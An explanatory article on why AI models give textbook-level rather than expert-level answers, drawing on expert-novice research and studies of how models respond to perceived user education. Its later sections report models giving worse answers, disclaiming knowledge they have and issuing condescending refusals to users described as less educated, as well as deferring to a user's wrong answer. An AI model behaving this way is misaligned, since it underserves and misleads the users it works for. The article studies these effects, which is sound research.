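# Getting expert-level answers from AI models that also know the novice-level ones

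## What separates an expert's answer from a novice's

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text they learned from includes specialists' work as well as school textbooks, encyclopedias, forum posts and many popular errors, so one model can hold several answers to the same question. Its default answer, the one it gives without special prompting, is often at the level of an introductory textbook even where the model can produce something better. Latent knowledge is researchers' term for what a model has stored but does not show in its ordinary answers. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show knowledge or ability it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. It matters to people who want to use a model's best answers and to people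 who measure what models can do, since a test that draws out only the textbook answer will understate the model's ability.

Since the 1970s, well before language models, psychologists and education researchers have studied students to learn how beginners' answers differ from specialists' answers. Most of what we know about these differences comes from their research.

### One question, three answers

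Why does a wing produce lift, the force that holds an aircraft up?

Many people explain how a wing produces lift with a misconception, a wrong belief that many learners share and that tends to survive teaching. They say that air has farther to go over the wing's curved top than along its flatter bottom. Because air that splits at the front edge must, in their account, meet again at the back, the air on top has to move faster. Faster air has lower pressure, by Bernoulli's principle, so the higher pressure below pushes the wing up. NASA's *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* lists this among the most widely circulated incorrect explanations of lift.

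The theory fails mostly because nothing makes the two streams of air reach the back edge of the wing together. In *How do wings work?* (2003), Babinsky released a line of smoke ahead of a wing section in a wind tunnel and filmed it. The smoke that went over the top reached the back edge clearly ahead of the smoke that went underneath. Babinsky adds that, in theory, a wing on which the two streams did arrive together would produce no lift. A wing also doesn't need a longer upper surface to produce lift. A sail has nearly the same length on both sides, a paper aeroplane has a flat wing, and aerobatic pilots fly upside down with the longer surface underneath. The speed that equal arrival would require also gives far less lift than engineers measure. Still, air does move faster over the top, and the pressure there is lower. NASA attributes the theory's appeal to how many of its parts are correct.

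A better account, and one that a school textbook could print, starts from the bending of the air. Air that follows a curved path needs a force towards the inside of the curve, and with friction set aside only a difference in pressure can supply it. So the pressure must fall towards the inside. Babinsky derives the rule from Newton's second law:

$$\frac{dp}{dn} = \rho\,\frac{v^2}{R}$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $n$ is distance outward from the centre of the curve, $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ its speed and $R$ the radius of the curve. Pressure changes more steeply when the flow is faster or the curve is tighter. The flow curves more and more from the undisturbed air high above a wing down to its upper surface, and the pressure drops below that of the atmosphere. Pressure rises above atmospheric from far below the wing up to its lower surface, and the pressure difference between the two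 surfaces produces lift.

This is a textbook-level answer, one that is right as a first approximation but leaves out the conditions, exceptions and disputes an expert would raise. It assumes the flow curves without explaining why. An article on lift in Scientific American points out that Bernoulli's rule has the same gap, because it relates speed to pressure but doesn't explain why the air above the wing moves faster. An engineer also cannot calculate the lift without knowing how much the flow bends.

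Specialists begin by accepting both common explanations of lift, "Bernoulli" (pressure differences hold the wing up) and "Newton" (the wing pushes air down and the air pushes back), which popular arguments treat as rivals. NASA's *Bernoulli and Newton* explains that both are correct. Adding up the pressure over the wing's whole surface gives the same force as adding up the changes in the air's velocity.

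They then turn to the quantity that fixes how large the force is. Circulation, written $\Gamma$, is the total that results from following a closed loop around the wing and adding up the air's velocity along it. When the air above outruns the air below, $\Gamma$ is not zero. For a two-dimensional slice of wing the lift is

$$L = \rho\, U\, \Gamma$$

where $U$ is the speed of the oncoming air. University courses teach this formula, and it appears in Virginia Tech's *Chapter 3. Additional Aerodynamics Tools*, so "textbook-level" has to mean the level of an introductory textbook.

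The equations for steady, frictionless flow do not determine the circulation $\Gamma$, as Taha (2026) explains in *A Response to "Application of Gauss's Principle to the Classical Airfoil Lift Problem"*. Every flow of the form $u = u_0 + \Gamma u_1$, where $u_0$ is the flow without circulation and $u_1$ is a pure swirl of unit strength, conserves momentum and mass, stays out of the solid wing and settles to the undisturbed wind far away. There are infinitely many such flows, each with its own lift. Engineers choose among them with the Kutta condition, which selects the physical flow as the only one whose speed stays finite at a perfectly sharp back edge.

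Specialists are careful about whether lift needs viscosity, the internal friction of air. Babinsky writes that lift can be explained without friction, but that strictly there would be no lift without it, because friction makes the air settle into the expected pattern. Taha writes that viscosity may be necessary while the circulation builds up, but that in steady flight a circulating flow solves the frictionless equations, and the Kutta condition only removes an infinity. The two accounts are compatible, though a reader who saw only the main claim of each would think they contradicted each other.

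The classical theory is also limited to steady flow over streamlined bodies at small angles to the wind, and it requires that sharp edge, which no real wing has. Rounding the edge often reduces lift by less than a tenth, but in simulations of one family of wing sections, a slight rounding removed about 30% at an angle of only 2 degrees. Gonzalez and Taha have proposed another rule, which selects the flow with the least total curvature. It works for rounded edges and approaches the Kutta value as the edge sharpens. The engineers David Peters and Robert Ormiston reject it. A news item from WashU, Peters's university, describes the proposal as "splashy but mathematically dubious", and Taha replies in a 2026 paper that the critics confuse basic concepts of mechanics. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. An expert-level answer is one that specialists would accept as correct, suitably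 qualified and up to date, so here it would say that the question is still open.

A novice-level answer is any answer below expert level, including both misconceptions and textbook simplifications. Correcting a misconception means removing something false, while a simplification needs something added. Either can be hard to spot. For example, the three answers about the wing all include lower pressure on top, and they differ only when applied to a flat plate, an inverted aircraft or a rounded edge.

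### What experts see in a problem

Experts know more facts than novices, but that describes the difference poorly. The classic evidence is a card-sorting experiment in Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. It used 24 mechanics problems from a standard university textbook, three from each of eight chapters, each typed on a card. The experts were eight advanced PhD students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Everyone sorted the cards into groups by how they would solve the problems, without pencil or paper, then sorted them again and explained the groups.

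The two groups looked alike by simple counts. Experts made 8.4 piles on average and novices made 8.6. An expert's four largest piles held 80% of the problems, compared with 74% for a novice's. Both groups nearly reproduced their own piles on the second attempt, so the novices were following a system too. The experts were slower at first, taking 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

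But the novices and experts put different problems together in their piles. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two problems about blocks on a slope. They were sorting by surface features: the objects in the problem, the physics words in its text, and the layout of the scene. Six of the eight experts paired problems that looked nothing alike but can both be solved with conservation of energy, and six made a similar pair for Newton's second law. The two groups shared five of the 20 categories that came up more than once.

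Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that varied surface features independently of the underlying principle, including two with the same wording up to the final question. A novice sorted the problems by the objects in them, while a physics professor sorted them by physical law and differed from the researchers' own classification on one problem. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, grouping the problems by principle but then splitting the groups by features such as whether there was a spring. This second experiment tested one person at each level, so it illustrates the pattern more than it establishes it.

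A smaller exercise is more relevant to the wing. The researchers gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about a type of problem, such as "inclined plane". One novice talked at length about angles, masses, heights and friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without saying how to use it. One of the experts opened with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and gave the conditions under which each applies. Then she described the angles, masses and friction, much as the novice had. Her knowledge included his, plus rules for when to use each part. When other experts and novices circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the experts' words were almost always a subset of the novices'. But the experts inferred more from the same words, reading "neglecting friction", for instance, as a sign that no outside force acts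 and that momentum is therefore conserved.

Later studies found a somewhat less clear divide between experts and novices. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, confirmed that experts judge mostly by deep structure, but found that misleading surface similarities clearly hurt their judgements too. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with whole classes and some of the original problems, and got results that contrast with those of 1981. The original study is good evidence that there are two ways of organising the same material, but with only eight people in each group, it is weaker evidence of how neatly people divide between them.

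### Wrong theories or misplaced fragments

Researchers disagree about what underlies a novice's wrong answer. For most of the 1980s, the usual view was that students arrive with their own wrong theories, which are stable, widespread and resistant to teaching. The best-known example is the belief that anything in motion must have a force pushing it along. The psychologist John Clement traced errors about pendulums, tossed coins and orbiting rockets to this belief. Physics teachers as well as their pupils have turned out to believe that a battery delivers the same current whatever the circuit. If misconceptions are like this, teaching has to confront them and replace them with the right theory.

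Michelene Chi, who led the sorting study, later offered an account of why some novice misconceptions persist. *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) summarises her view that the learner has put a concept in the wrong category and must move it to another to learn it. For example, beginners treat energy as a kind of substance, while physicists treat it as a process. If Chi is right, extra facts about energy will not help beginners much, because they will take them as facts about a substance.

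Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, accept the experimental results but reject the view that what students know is mostly error that teachers must clear away. People build new knowledge out of what they already have, so if that were mostly error, it would be hard to see what expertise could grow from. They propose that knowledge is a system of many small elements, and that experts and novices share many of these but use them in different contexts and under different conditions. In their view, learning consists mainly of refining and rearranging these elements.

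One of their examples shows the appeal of this. Many middle-school pupils compare 3.4 with 3.671 by ignoring the decimal point. They say 3.671 is larger because 3671 is more than 34. That answer is right by luck, since the same method would put 3.125 above 3.4. The method works for whole numbers, and mathematicians use it there too, but the pupils don't know where it stops working. The wing story is similar. Bernoulli's rule also belongs in the expert's answer, but the novice applies it with the wrong speed.

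A person with a stable wrong theory should make the same mistake however the question is put, while a person with a stock of fragments should go right or wrong depending on which fragment the question brings to mind. Clement's pendulum, coin and rocket examples support the first prediction. Probably both kinds of error exist. The fragment view looks stronger for the decimals example and much of the wing example, and Chi's account looks stronger where the beginner has the wrong kind of thing in mind from the start. Smith and colleagues note reports, some of them Clement's own, of students who hold the misconception alongside the correct method, and both views have to account for such people.

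### Two answers in one head

Psychologists call this coexistence, and they can test for it fairly directly. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel of Occidental College wrote 200 short statements about ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, and asked people to judge them true or false as fast as they could without losing accuracy. On half of the statements intuition and science agree, as in "The moon revolves around the Earth" (true) and "The sun revolves around the moon" (false). On the other half they conflict, as in "The Earth revolves around the sun" (true). If learning the science had erased the childhood theory, people should find the conflicting statements no harder than the others.

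Scientific American describes the main experiment, which tested 150 college students. Shtulman and Young's *Why Do Logically Incompatible Beliefs Seem Psychologically Compatible?* reports that people were less accurate on the counterintuitive statements, and slower even when they got them right. In an earlier run, 65 students correctly judged about 84% of the statements on which intuition and science agree and about 63% of those on which they conflict, averaged over ten subjects. The conflicting statements also took longer in every subject, by between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds on judgements that lasted three or four seconds.

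The accuracy figures alone cannot establish coexistence. Students scored 50% on the conflicting statements in mechanics and 47% in evolution, about what guessing would give, and some of them had surely never learned the science. The response times are better evidence. Even when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, students took longer on the conflicting statements, and the delay was statistically significant in nine of the ten subjects. Some of these statements may just be less familiar, since "coral is alive" is an odder sentence than "fish are alive". The researchers balanced the statements for form and length, but that does not rule out familiarity as an explanation.

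Specialists make a harder test, because biologists know plants well. Young children deny that plants are alive, since plants do not move about. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill found that biology professors at Yale were still slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston tested physical scientists from top-ranked American universities. The scientists judged explanations of natural events, some of which wrongly gave nature a purpose, like "clouds are for raining". One group had unlimited time and another had to answer quickly. Under time pressure the scientists accepted more of the false purposes, but their accuracy on control items stayed high, so haste alone does not explain the result. They accepted fewer than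 undergraduates or other adults of their age did. But in a second study they did no better than humanities scholars, which suggests that long education weakens the habit and that a career in physical science adds little.

Illness can also reveal these earlier, intuitive beliefs. Shtulman and Young describe patients with Alzheimer's disease who, unlike healthy people of the same age, judge fire and wind to be alive and define life by movement, as small children do, even without a time limit. The review also cites brain scans in which physics experts show extra activity in regions that help suppress responses when they reject an intuitive falsehood, such as the idea that heavy things fall faster. Those regions have other functions too, so the scans are weaker evidence than the behaviour.

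The childhood theory, then, can outlast decades of professional training. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, mention an experiment in which a short tutorial helped adults close the gap in accuracy but not the gap in speed. The tutorial changed which answer people gave, but the two answers still competed. A hasty novice-level answer from an expert of any kind is therefore poor evidence that the expert lacks a better one.

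### How a language model learns and answers

These studies are of people, who form their first theories in childhood and learn the science years later. A language model is trained on writing by beginners and experts mixed together. The human studies give a reason to look for both answers in a model, but they can't show that both are there.

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and computer code. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token more probable. This trains the model to predict text whether or not the text is true. A good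 model therefore learns to continue both a forum post with the equal-transit story and a journal article on the Kutta condition, each in its own style.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues documents. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it on examples of good replies and then on ratings. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. When a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correct answers directly. Training by ratings and rewards is called reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is any additional training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.

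A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It contains the user's question and often instructions from the developer that the user never sees. The prompt changes how probable each continuation is, but not the model's weights. The model produces its answer by sampling, which means it repeatedly draws a token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore get different answers. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how much they vary. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the probability of that token is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the top-scoring token, and at a high one it picks less likely tokens more often.

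Many recent models also generate text, usually called "thinking", before the final answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a model can use this text to work through steps, or to try an approach and drop it. Thinking text can improve an answer even if it doesn't accurately record how the model reached it.

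## Why a model gives the simpler answer when it knows the better one

Pretraining leaves a model able to continue text at many levels, and there are four main explanations for why it answers a plain question at a simpler level than it could. The model may imitate its training text, where introductory writing is common. It may match the level of the person asking. It may estimate what that person can understand. Or the people who rated its answers during training may have favored the ones they could follow. All four could be true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven. A model can also fail to recall something it has stored, or underperform on purpose, but those causes need different tests.

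### Copying the typical writer

The case for imitation starts from pretraining. A model that predicts text well has to allow for everyone who might have written it. For a question $q$ and a possible answer $a$, we can write

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_w p(w \mid q)\; p(a \mid w, q)$$

where $w$ runs over kinds of writer, $p(w \mid q)$ is the chance that this kind of writer is answering such a question, and $p(a \mid w, q)$ is the chance that they would give this answer. Suppose that plain questions about wings turn up mostly on homework sites, and that three quarters of the people who answer there tell the equal-transit story. A perfect predictor would tell it three quarters of the time too, even if it had also learned the Kutta condition. A low temperature makes this worse. If the two answers part ways at a single token, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, then a temperature of 0.5 turns those into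 0.9 and 0.1. The numbers are invented, but they show how a model could hold the expert-level answer and hardly ever give it.

The formula also shows that the explanation depends more on who tends to write the text that follows a question phrased this way than on how much beginner-level and expert-level writing the web holds overall. People often remark that the web holds more beginner-level writing, which is plausible, but it is much harder to count who writes the text that follows a particular phrasing.

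The classic evidence is "TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods", in which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions they wrote to draw out common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Imitation would explain this, because a model that better predicts human text also copies popular errors more faithfully. If the models had simply been ignorant, the larger ones should have done better.

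TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for years, so a high score today could mean that a model no longer repeats the misconceptions or that it saw the answers in training. Low scores can also mislead. *TriEval* (2026), a small comparison of models on 60 of the questions, asked for only one letter. A Claude Haiku model replied with a full sentence saying that CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, which is correct but was marked wrong because of its format.

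*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models with only pretraining reproduce many of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of people, though usually at lower rates. So the errors are there before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. The lower rates suggest that a model does more than copy the average person. Part of the gap may arise because people who write about a subject tend to know more about it than people in general.

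### Choosing a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the idea that models imitate writers to explain how assistants behave. They work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, much as a novelist can. Later training refines one of them, called the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

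If Marks and colleagues are right, the default answer depends on what kind of character the Assistant is. A patient explainer who writes for the general public would give the textbook-level answer about the wing, even if the same model could write as an aerodynamicist. Marks and colleagues don't discuss textbook answers, so this is an application of their idea, not one of their findings.

Evidence that a model's answers depend on the implied speaker comes partly from side effects of fine-tuning. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. These results make sense if each training example is evidence about who is speaking, such as a malicious programmer or someone living in the nineteenth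 century, as well as a lesson about code or birds. The bird experiment is more relevant here because the training presumably didn't erase the fact that there are 50 states, yet the model's answer changed along with the implied speaker.

Marks and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal activity. One study found a pattern that marks the Assistant. The same pattern appeared in models that had only been pretrained, where it marks helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

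The account does not easily explain mistakes that no human character would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known better. They attribute most of the bizarre mistakes to limits of the underlying model, which corresponds to the author. That is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because it can attribute almost any wrong answer to either the character or the underlying model. Telling which applies requires separate evidence that the model has the right answer.

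Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is. A shorter version, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, adds that future assistants may behave less like personas if they go through longer and more intensive training after pretraining.

### When models play beginners

Researchers who build simulated pupils have found it surprisingly hard to get a model to play a character who knows less than it does. If a model's level of knowledge came with the character, the model should be able to play such a character.

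*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared AI models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, mostly aged 8 to 11, who had given more than 71,000 answers on reading comprehension tests. The models took the same kind of test and were told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be right. The pupils averaged 68.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%. Random guessing averaged 37.8%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. Stronger models were less realistic. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting how many points from the text a model could use when it answered.

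Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated primary-school pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil has a profile of what it knows and which errors it should keep making. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which the model broke the profile at least once. Knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had accounted for 66.9% of the breaches in a subtraction exercise, 55.4% in a science exercise and 36.5% in an addition exercise. Less often, the pupil noticed its own misconception, or learned from the teacher when its profile didn't allow it. Because every conversation contained a breach, these figures describe the kinds of failure, not how common failure is.

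Xu and colleagues then recreated some of the situations. When GPT-5.3-chat got only the teacher's question, it broke the subtraction profile in 61.7% of trials. With the earlier conversation included, the rate was 70% to 90%, depending on how the researchers supplied it. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, which seems to contradict Balog and Bakken. The instructions probably explain the difference. Xu and colleagues listed the errors to make, and a stronger model follows a list better. Balog and Bakken left the model to work out what a typical pupil gets wrong.

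*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models imitating novices who talk through a problem were too coherent and too wordy, and overestimated how often learners would succeed. It compares this to the expert blind spot, which is experts' difficulty in seeing a problem as a beginner does. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which prompts meant to weaken a model lowered its scores but did not reliably produce the errors that learners make. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models cannot truly "unknow" an expert's methods.

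That last claim may be too strong. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play game characters who could not hear a remark containing a secret, or could not understand its language. The model's input included the remark and data showing what the character could perceive. Each scene had a twin with a different secret, and Zhang subtracted the rate at which models mentioned the twin's secret to correct for lucky guesses. After this correction, eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, used the secret at a rate of about 70 percentage points. When asked separately, most of them correctly said what the character had perceived. But five of six proprietary models rarely used the secret, and three of those stayed at or below 1 point.

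So current models can hold knowledge back, although in some the ability is fragile. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised the score of the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 96 points. A combination of four changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21.

These results make it unlikely that a default answer comes from a character who doesn't know any better. Many models reveal knowledge even when told to withhold it, so it would be strange if they withheld it perfectly without being told to. A character who knows the subject and simplifies it, as a teacher would, fits the evidence better. That could explain textbook-level answers, but copying common text remains the better explanation for misconceptions, because a good teacher doesn't state falsehoods as fact. The better answer in these experiments was usually easy, often primary-school arithmetic or a fact stated in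 the prompt, so models may give a specialist's account of lift much less readily.

### Matching the asker

A model might also pitch its answer at the level of the question. The most quoted evidence comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, for which Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand the replies. Averaged by country, the two estimates correlated at r = 0.925 across 117 countries, and the correlation across US states was 0.928. Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude can respond in a highly sophisticated way but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated.

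The estimates measure reading level, not accuracy. Written like a research paper, the equal-transit story would take many years of schooling to read and still be false. An expert-level answer can also be short and plain.

The correlation also doesn't show that sophisticated prompts cause sophisticated replies, because the topic could drive both. Requests about software needed 13.8 years of schooling on average, and so did Claude's replies to them. For everyday life, the figures were 9.1 for requests and 9.4 for replies. A country with many programmers would therefore score high on both measures even if Claude never adjusted its replies to the user. Averaging by country also smooths out differences between individual conversations, which usually makes a correlation look stronger. And because Claude rated both the prompts and the replies, any quirk in its ratings would affect both. Appel and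 colleagues caution that measures like these are not necessarily causal factors.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) kept each request the same and varied only how well it was written. They had a model translate real users' Chinese prompts into English several times each, varying the quality of the content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. Then 34 open-weight models answered the same 5,000 prompts. Prompts with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got replies that were weaker in those respects, but the models did not copy spelling mistakes. Better grammar in the prompt went with slightly weaker writing in the reply, which simple mirroring doesn't explain.

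The overall quality of the replies also rose slightly. Moving up one level on a four-level scale of prompt writing was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point quality scale, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

This is better evidence of matching than the correlation is, because the users' requests stayed roughly the same. It is still weak evidence about expert knowledge, because the tasks were things like summaries, emails and stories, and the language model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with human graders. Some of the effect may not be matching, because at the lowest level of "content" Zhou and colleagues asked the translating model for vague or off-topic ideas, which gave the answering models less to work with. Matching can explain why a plain question gets a plainly worded answer, but it is much less clear whether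 matching also makes the answer less correct.

### Guesses about the user

A model's answers may also depend on who the user appears to be. In 2022, Perez and colleagues added a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before TruthfulQA questions. They reported that models endorsed more misconceptions for the uneducated user. They called this sandbagging, a word that now usually means deliberately underperforming on a test.

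Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that Perez and colleagues had not tested publicly available models or reported how the models did without a biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a fuller version of the test with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. The models answered all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, both without a biography and with biographies that varied the user's education, English proficiency and country.

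All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA when given a less educated user's biography than when given none. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy clearly fell, while GPT-4's small drop was not statistically significant. There was weaker evidence that Llama's accuracy fell for less educated users who were also non-native speakers.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals. It declined to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% without a biography. In one reply it said that the question seemed outside the user's "life experiences" in their "small village". When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read Claude's refusals to less educated users, they judged about 44% of them condescending, patronising or mocking. Claude had often answered the same questions correctly for other users, so it knew the answers. But the biographies were caricatures, as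 the researchers acknowledge, and few people describe their lives before asking a multiple-choice question.

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the effect that Perez and colleagues had reported, but could not. They chose 150 tasks from each of five reasoning benchmarks, checked all 750 by hand, and put a biography of an educated or uneducated user before each task. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, which was not significant. Accuracy was 0.1% higher with the uneducated biography than with the educated one. A study of this size could miss an effect of a percentage point or two, but probably not a large one.

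Both studies tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement. The questions may explain some of it. Every TruthfulQA question is built around a popular falsehood, which gives the model an obvious wrong answer, while most reasoning problems have no such answer. But this doesn't explain everything, because Vaugrante and colleagues included some trick questions with tempting wrong answers, as well as a set of science questions, and still found no effect. They also worded their biographies differently and used a temperature of zero.

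In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that education may be the wrong thing to focus on. They put one-sentence descriptions of the user before questions from five factual datasets. The table shows some of the results for two Claude models, as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| User description | Sonnet 3, biomedical | Sonnet 3.5, biomedical | Sonnet 3.5, advanced science |
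|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| Beginning reader | 31.0 | 51.1 | 48.5 |
| Advanced reader | 40.8 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Low authority, such as a school pupil | 49.2 | 57.6 | 51.7 |
| High authority, such as a specialist | 44.6 | 56.2 | 51.3 |

Both models did worse for beginning readers, but on the biomedical questions both did better for low-authority users than for specialists. User descriptions unrelated to the question lowered scores far more, cutting Sonnet 3's biomedical score from 40.2% to 18.1%. Akpinar and colleagues looked at 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model's output disclaimed knowledge of something it had answered without the description. When a user described as a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft, the response was only that the question didn't seem related to the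 user's background.

The more advanced models in the study varied less. The models had a standing instruction to answer objectively, and early trials suggested that the effects were usually larger without it.

All of these studies put the information about the user into words, so a model could be reacting to the wording itself. A 2026 experiment instead changed the model's internal activity, using earlier work by Chen and colleagues. They had trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to detect a chat model's estimates of a user's age, education and income. An experimenter can change one of these estimates without changing the conversation by pushing the activity in the matching direction, which is called steering.

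The experiment used Llama-2-13b-chat and 1,000 grade-school maths problems. In each conversation, the model had already given the right answer, and the user insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. The model switched to the wrong answer 62% of the time. This rose to 97% when the model was steered to treat the user as educated and fell to 39% when it was steered the other way. Random steering of the same kind had no effect. In a follow-up where the model had made the mistake and the user was right, users whom the model treated as uneducated had more trouble getting it to accept their correction.

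Both results look like deference to people who seem to know more. Deferring is often sensible, but it makes little sense when the model has already done the sum correctly. Deference is different from simplifying an answer for a beginner, so this experiment neither confirms nor refutes what Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. It does show that a model's estimate of the user can change whether its answer is right, though it tested only one old and fairly weak model on one task.

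None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Akpinar and colleagues' results suggest that the problem shrinks as models improve. But chatbots can now remember details about a user between conversations, which gives them more to base a guess on.

### Raters who reward what they can follow

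The ratings that turn a pretrained model into an assistant could also favour simpler answers. For example, a rater who has never heard of the Kutta condition might have to choose between two explanations of lift. One is clear and familiar, while the other is longer, full of qualifications, and at odds with what the rater learned at school. The first looks safer because the rater has no good way to tell the second from confident nonsense.

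Even a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. In the usual method, developers use the ratings to give every answer a score $r$, chosen so that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If raters choose the textbook-level answer over the expert-level one 60% of the time, the two answers' scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. In the standard theory, training the model fully on these scores multiplies the odds of the textbook-level answer over the expert-level one by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise nearly 60-fold. Real training never fits the theory exactly, but it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

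We lack direct evidence that this happens. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, following Perez and colleagues, suggest that raters with little expertise probably favour answers that confirm what they already believe. They offer this as a possible reason for their results but don't test it. It also wouldn't be enough on its own to explain why less educated users get worse answers. Raters who reward a familiar error would teach the model to give that error to everyone, so the model would also have to learn which users reward which answers.

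Pretrained models make typical human errors before anyone rates their answers, so raters can't be the original source of these misconceptions, though they could make them more or less common. Raters may prefer text that sounds typical, whether or not it is correct. Rewarding answers that a computer has checked avoids relying on raters' preferences, but no program can easily check whether an explanation has the right caveats.

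Developers could test this idea by having specialists and laypeople rate the same pairs of answers, then training one copy of a model on each set of ratings. If the copy trained on the specialists' ratings gave more expert-level answers by default, the raters would be at least part of the cause.

Appel and colleagues note that a developer can give a model a standing instruction to use language a middle-school student could understand. Users normally don't see such instructions, so a simple answer from a commercial chatbot may only reflect how the company set it up.

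### How far the comparison with people goes

Shtulman and Valcarcel's students were still influenced by a childhood theory after they had learned the science, and a model can likewise produce both the popular answer and the correct one. In Smith and colleagues' view, context brings out one piece of a human learner's knowledge or another, which also fairly describes what a prompt does to a model. Experts and models also both have trouble seeing a problem as a beginner does.

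The comparison with people is weaker on timing. A model is trained on beginners' and experts' writing during the same period, so the human studies give no reason to think that the simpler answer is older or more deeply fixed in it. The finding that scientists make more intuitive errors when rushed may not apply to models either. Unlike a real ten-year-old, a model playing one has to suppress what it knows.

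Misconceptions may also spread more widely in models than in pupils, who can usually still solve other kinds of problem when they make one kind of algebra mistake. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models to make one such mistake at a time, for example multiplying out $a(bx + c)$ as $abx + c$. The models began to make the mistake in problems where it didn't belong, and they got worse at solving those problems. Mixing in correct examples prevented this, even when they made up only a quarter of the training set. Models that learned ten mistakes together didn't need the correct examples. None of the models learned a mistake from wrong final answers alone; the training examples had to show the faulty step.

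Liu and colleagues introduced these errors deliberately, whereas a model that picks up a misconception from ordinary text is also trained on plenty of correct work. Still, their results suggest that a list of common student mistakes is an incomplete guide to where a model will go wrong.

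## Building a test that tells the levels apart

A test for expert-level answers needs questions on which those answers differ from lower-level ones. Most tests mark an answer right or wrong, and a textbook-level answer usually passes as right. The earlier wing example shows this problem.

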